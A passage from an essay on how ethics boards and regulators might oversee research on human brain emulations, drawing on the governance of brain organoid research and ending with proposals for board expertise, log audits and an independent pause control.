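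European data protection law has more force. If the donor is alive, the copies' memories are personal data, and a national regulator can order a company to erase them or stop processing them. A regulator could stop the example study this way, but it would be acting for the donor, and erasure might be worse for a copy than the experiment.

Governments could also regulate the companies that supply the computers. At the prices given earlier, running 200 copies for a month would cost billions of dollars, so only a few data centres could do it. A law requiring their operators to check for a board's approval before hosting a human emulation would be easier to enforce than a rule for every laboratory, but it would work less well as computing became cheaper.

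### What happened with brain organoids

Regulators have already had to decide how to handle research material that might one day be conscious. In *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue* (2018), Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues advised existing boards to recruit brain organoid specialists or consult them. They suggested that institutions could also set up new committees, and asked whether an organoid might someday need someone "loosely akin to a guardian".

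Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral limits of brain organoid research*, proposed more definite limits. Organoids less developed than a fetal brain at 20 weeks would face only the existing rules on human tissue. They chose 20 weeks to be cautious, since some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks. For more developed organoids, researchers would have to show that the benefits justified the possible harm, that they couldn't use non-conscious material instead, and that they were using as few organoids as possible. They could cause severe long-term suffering only for a critically important purpose. If organoids might develop advanced abilities, researchers would also have to screen for them and generally meet any resulting needs, perhaps including a need for company.

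Koplin and Savulescu's limits would place a human emulation in the most protected group, but the protection would still be too weak. The limits don't require an organoid's consent, because Koplin and Savulescu assume that even a conscious organoid would not be a person. They explain personhood through capacities such as autonomy, rationality and self-awareness, which an emulated adult would have if it were conscious. The limits would suit an emulated piece of cortex better, although a review board would need a way to judge it other than comparing it with a fetus.

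They also favour tests of function, such as measuring the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Researchers could run this kind of test on an emulation with unusual precision, since they could record every simulated voltage. But a pass, like an emulation's own claim to be conscious, would show only that the emulation was accurate.

Official bodies have mostly preferred to wait before adding oversight. A 2021 report from the US National Academies suggested that current oversight was sufficient, according to Heidt in *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*. The International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines the same year. It asks researchers to report work on organoids in a dish, but doesn't require a committee to review it, however complex the organoid.

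China has gone furthest. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialist ethics committees, fresh consent from donors when research takes an unexpected direction, and monitoring for signs of consciousness by several methods. They don't give numerical thresholds, so a laboratory would have to decide which readings were worrying.

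The Nuffield Council's own report, published in May 2026, advises against a new UK law for now. Its working group thought that organoids were models of the brain rather than brains, and too simple to need legal protection. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics made nine recommendations, including these:

- The government should work out options for regulating new biotechnologies later.
- Regulators, funders, tissue banks and journal editors should write guidance together, including a shared definition of sentience and a list of its possible signs.
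- Research institutions, including companies, should keep a record of every organoid project.
- Tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad for uses that UK law or accepted ethical standards would not allow.

By July 2026 the guidance was in early discussions, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

More than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar, California, in November 2025 to discuss how to oversee organoid research across countries. One working group complained that nobody knew how much of this research was being done. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (September 2026) proposes two or three years of work to produce draft guidelines, a system for monitoring the field and a design for a permanent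 organisation. The participants generally wanted this organisation to advise rather than regulate. Collins's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* reports a broad feeling that fixed prohibitions could hold back treatments. That worry is reasonable, but people who work in a field often prefer light rules for it, and one of the organisers, Sergiu Pasca, is a pioneer of the technology.

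The organoid debate has therefore produced much advice and very little binding law. That may be acceptable for organoids, which are simple and improve gradually, but it would be a bad model for human emulations. The Nuffield Council's main reason for waiting is that an organoid isn't enough like a brain, whereas a successful emulation is by definition very like one. Seven years passed between the 2018 article and the Asilomar meeting, whereas the example study would take 30 days. Governments would need rules ready before anyone started a human emulation, perhaps while laboratories were still working on mice.

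The newest international text on brain technology, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, doesn't fill the gap. UNESCO describes neurotechnology as technology that interacts with the human nervous system. Scanning a living donor fits that description, and UNESCO's concern for neural data could extend to the scan. An emulation has no biological nervous system, so it would most naturally count as data about the donor rather than as someone whose rights need protection. The Recommendation also isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

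### Which committee should review emulations

Four kinds of committee could plausibly do the job.

| Committee | Advantage | Main weakness for human emulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-subjects board | It already deals with consent, withdrawal and privacy | It mostly reviews documents and may know little about software |
| Animal-research committee | It has experience with subjects that can't complain, and inspects the premises | It can approve serious harm without consent |
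| Stem-cell committee | It is used to material of uncertain moral status | Only some institutions have one, and its expertise is in cells |
| New specialist body | It could combine the right skills and compare laboratories | It would start with no legal authority and no track record |

The human-subjects board seems the best choice to review research on a human emulation, because the other committees aren't designed for research that needs an adult subject's consent. It should also inspect facilities regularly, as animal committees in the United States normally do every six months. Research on emulated animals should go to the animal committee, in keeping with Sandberg's principle of analogy.

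A local board would still need help with questions that go beyond one study. Asilomar participants suggested a permanent consultation service for the committees that review organoid research. A similar service for emulations could advise on consciousness, keep a register of scans and warn boards about faults found elsewhere. The service would also make it harder for a laboratory to take a rejected protocol to another board without mentioning the rejection.

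### Whether boards protect subjects

In 2015 Stuart Nicholls and colleagues reviewed the research on ethics boards and found 198 relevant articles but no controlled trials of review procedures. The studies tended to measure how boards were organised and how long reviews took. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argued the same year that there was little evidence on whether boards protect people. In 2019 Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues were still urging researchers to measure how well boards protect people instead of the quality of the paperwork.

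The evidence is thin partly because a proper experiment would be hard to run. US law requires review for most of the studies that matter, so no comparable group goes without it. Serious harm is also fairly rare. If one subject in 1,000 would suffer serious avoidable harm without review, and review halved this rate, a trial would need about 47,000 subjects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also miss the dangerous studies that researchers never propose because they expect a board to refuse them.

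The limited evidence gives some grounds for concern. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then sent three commercial boards a protocol for pouring a litre of the gel into patients' abdomens after surgery. Two boards rejected it and the third approved it unanimously. In 2023 the GAO reported that the federal research-protection office aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, although the country had about 2,300 boards. The Food and Drug Administration inspected many more, but neither agency could say how effective the boards were.

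Two of the three boards caught the fake study, and three boards are too few to tell much about the rest, so none of this shows that boards fail. The test was a good idea, and a regulator could use it on boards that review emulation research by sending them protocols with known flaws. If a board caught 15 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent, so the regulator would have to pool results from many boards.

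In a 2013 paper, the philosopher John Basl argued that research on artificial consciousness may wrong the beings it creates, just as research on people and animals can wrong its subjects. In 2019 he and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that committees of AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and members of the public weigh the risks and benefits of AI research. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected these committees to approve all the AI research then under way.

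Basl's argument establishes that there may be someone to protect. It doesn't establish that a committee would protect them, and he and Schwitzgebel modelled theirs partly on animal committees, whose effectiveness is also uncertain. But a board can be worth having even if it isn't very good. The test given earlier for a single protection, p × H > C, also works for review as a whole. H becomes e × S, where S is the harm the study would do to conscious copies and e is the share of it that review would prevent. With C as the cost of review, it is worth having when

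p × e × S > C

If there is a 10 percent chance that the copies are conscious (p = 0.1) and a rather poor board prevents a fifth of the harm, S has to be more than 50 times C. The example study could easily meet that test, since it puts 200 possible people at risk for four subjective years each, and a review might take a few weeks of skilled work. The delay wouldn't harm the copies, because they wouldn't be running yet, although patients might wait slightly longer for the results. The main danger is that a laboratory would use a weak board's approval as an excuse to stop worrying.

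### Who could speak for the copies

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave the warning, mentioned earlier, that conscious machines would have no representatives on any ethics committee. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities in order to study how they develop. He thinks any ethics committee in the democratic world would refuse, but might approve a machine with similar deficits because its members wouldn't see the resemblance.

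Metzinger was thinking of crude early machines, which couldn't argue their own case as a healthy human emulation could. The copies in the example study could best describe what the study was like, but the Common Rule's conflict-of-interest provision would bar them from voting on it. They could still answer the board's questions, as researchers may about their own studies. An emulation hosted elsewhere could vote, for the reasons given in the discussion of prisoner representatives.

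Farahany and Greely's idea of a guardian comes from American custody disputes, where a court can appoint someone other than the parents to represent the child's interests. A guardian would suit a copy too confused to express a view. Appointing one for a healthy copy would be a mistake, because a guardian decides what is good for someone, and a competent adult should have a lawyer who follows their instructions. If the memory edit left a copy unable to give instructions, the lawyer could ask the board to appoint a guardian, ideally one the copy had named before the edit.

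One lawyer couldn't represent all 200 copies. The edited copies might want the study to end early so that the laboratory could try to reverse the edit, while the controls might want it to continue because their funding would stop when the study did. The two groups would need separate lawyers, and any copy should be able to ask for its own.

A representative on the board could raise objections nobody else had thought of, but would have only one of nine votes. A representative who could talk to the copies privately and pause the study until the board met might be more useful to them than one who could only vote.

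### What the board would need

The board would need members who understood emulation software, clinical psychology and the scanning method. At least one member should be able to tell whether a laboratory's records were complete, because a board that relies on the researchers to interpret them can't check those records independently.

The copies would live through about seven million subjective hours, too many to review in full, so the board would have to take samples. If it chose one hour at random from every 100 subjective days of each copy's life, it would have 3,000 hours to examine. Reviewers who could read transcripts three times as fast as the events happened would need about 1,000 working hours, or a month for six people. That is affordable, and software could pick out further passages for them to read. The copies should know about the sampling, and their conversations with lawyers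 should be excluded.

Logs can also leave out whole runs, so the board should compare them with the computer's own usage records. If the machines did five percent more work than the logged runs required, the difference would be enough to run ten extra copies for the entire study. The extra work might have an innocent explanation, such as repeating failed calculations, but the laboratory would have to give it.

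Finally, the board would need a way to stop the run directly. At present a board suspends its approval and relies on the researchers to obey. If that took one day, the copies would live through another 50 days. A duty member should have a control that pauses every copy at once and that the laboratory can't override. A mistaken pause, like a false alarm from the monitoring software, would do little harm. The control shouldn't be able to delete anything. The laboratory shouldn't be able to delete anything either until the board had finished its inquiry, because a laboratory under investigation could otherwise destroy both the evidence and the witnesses.
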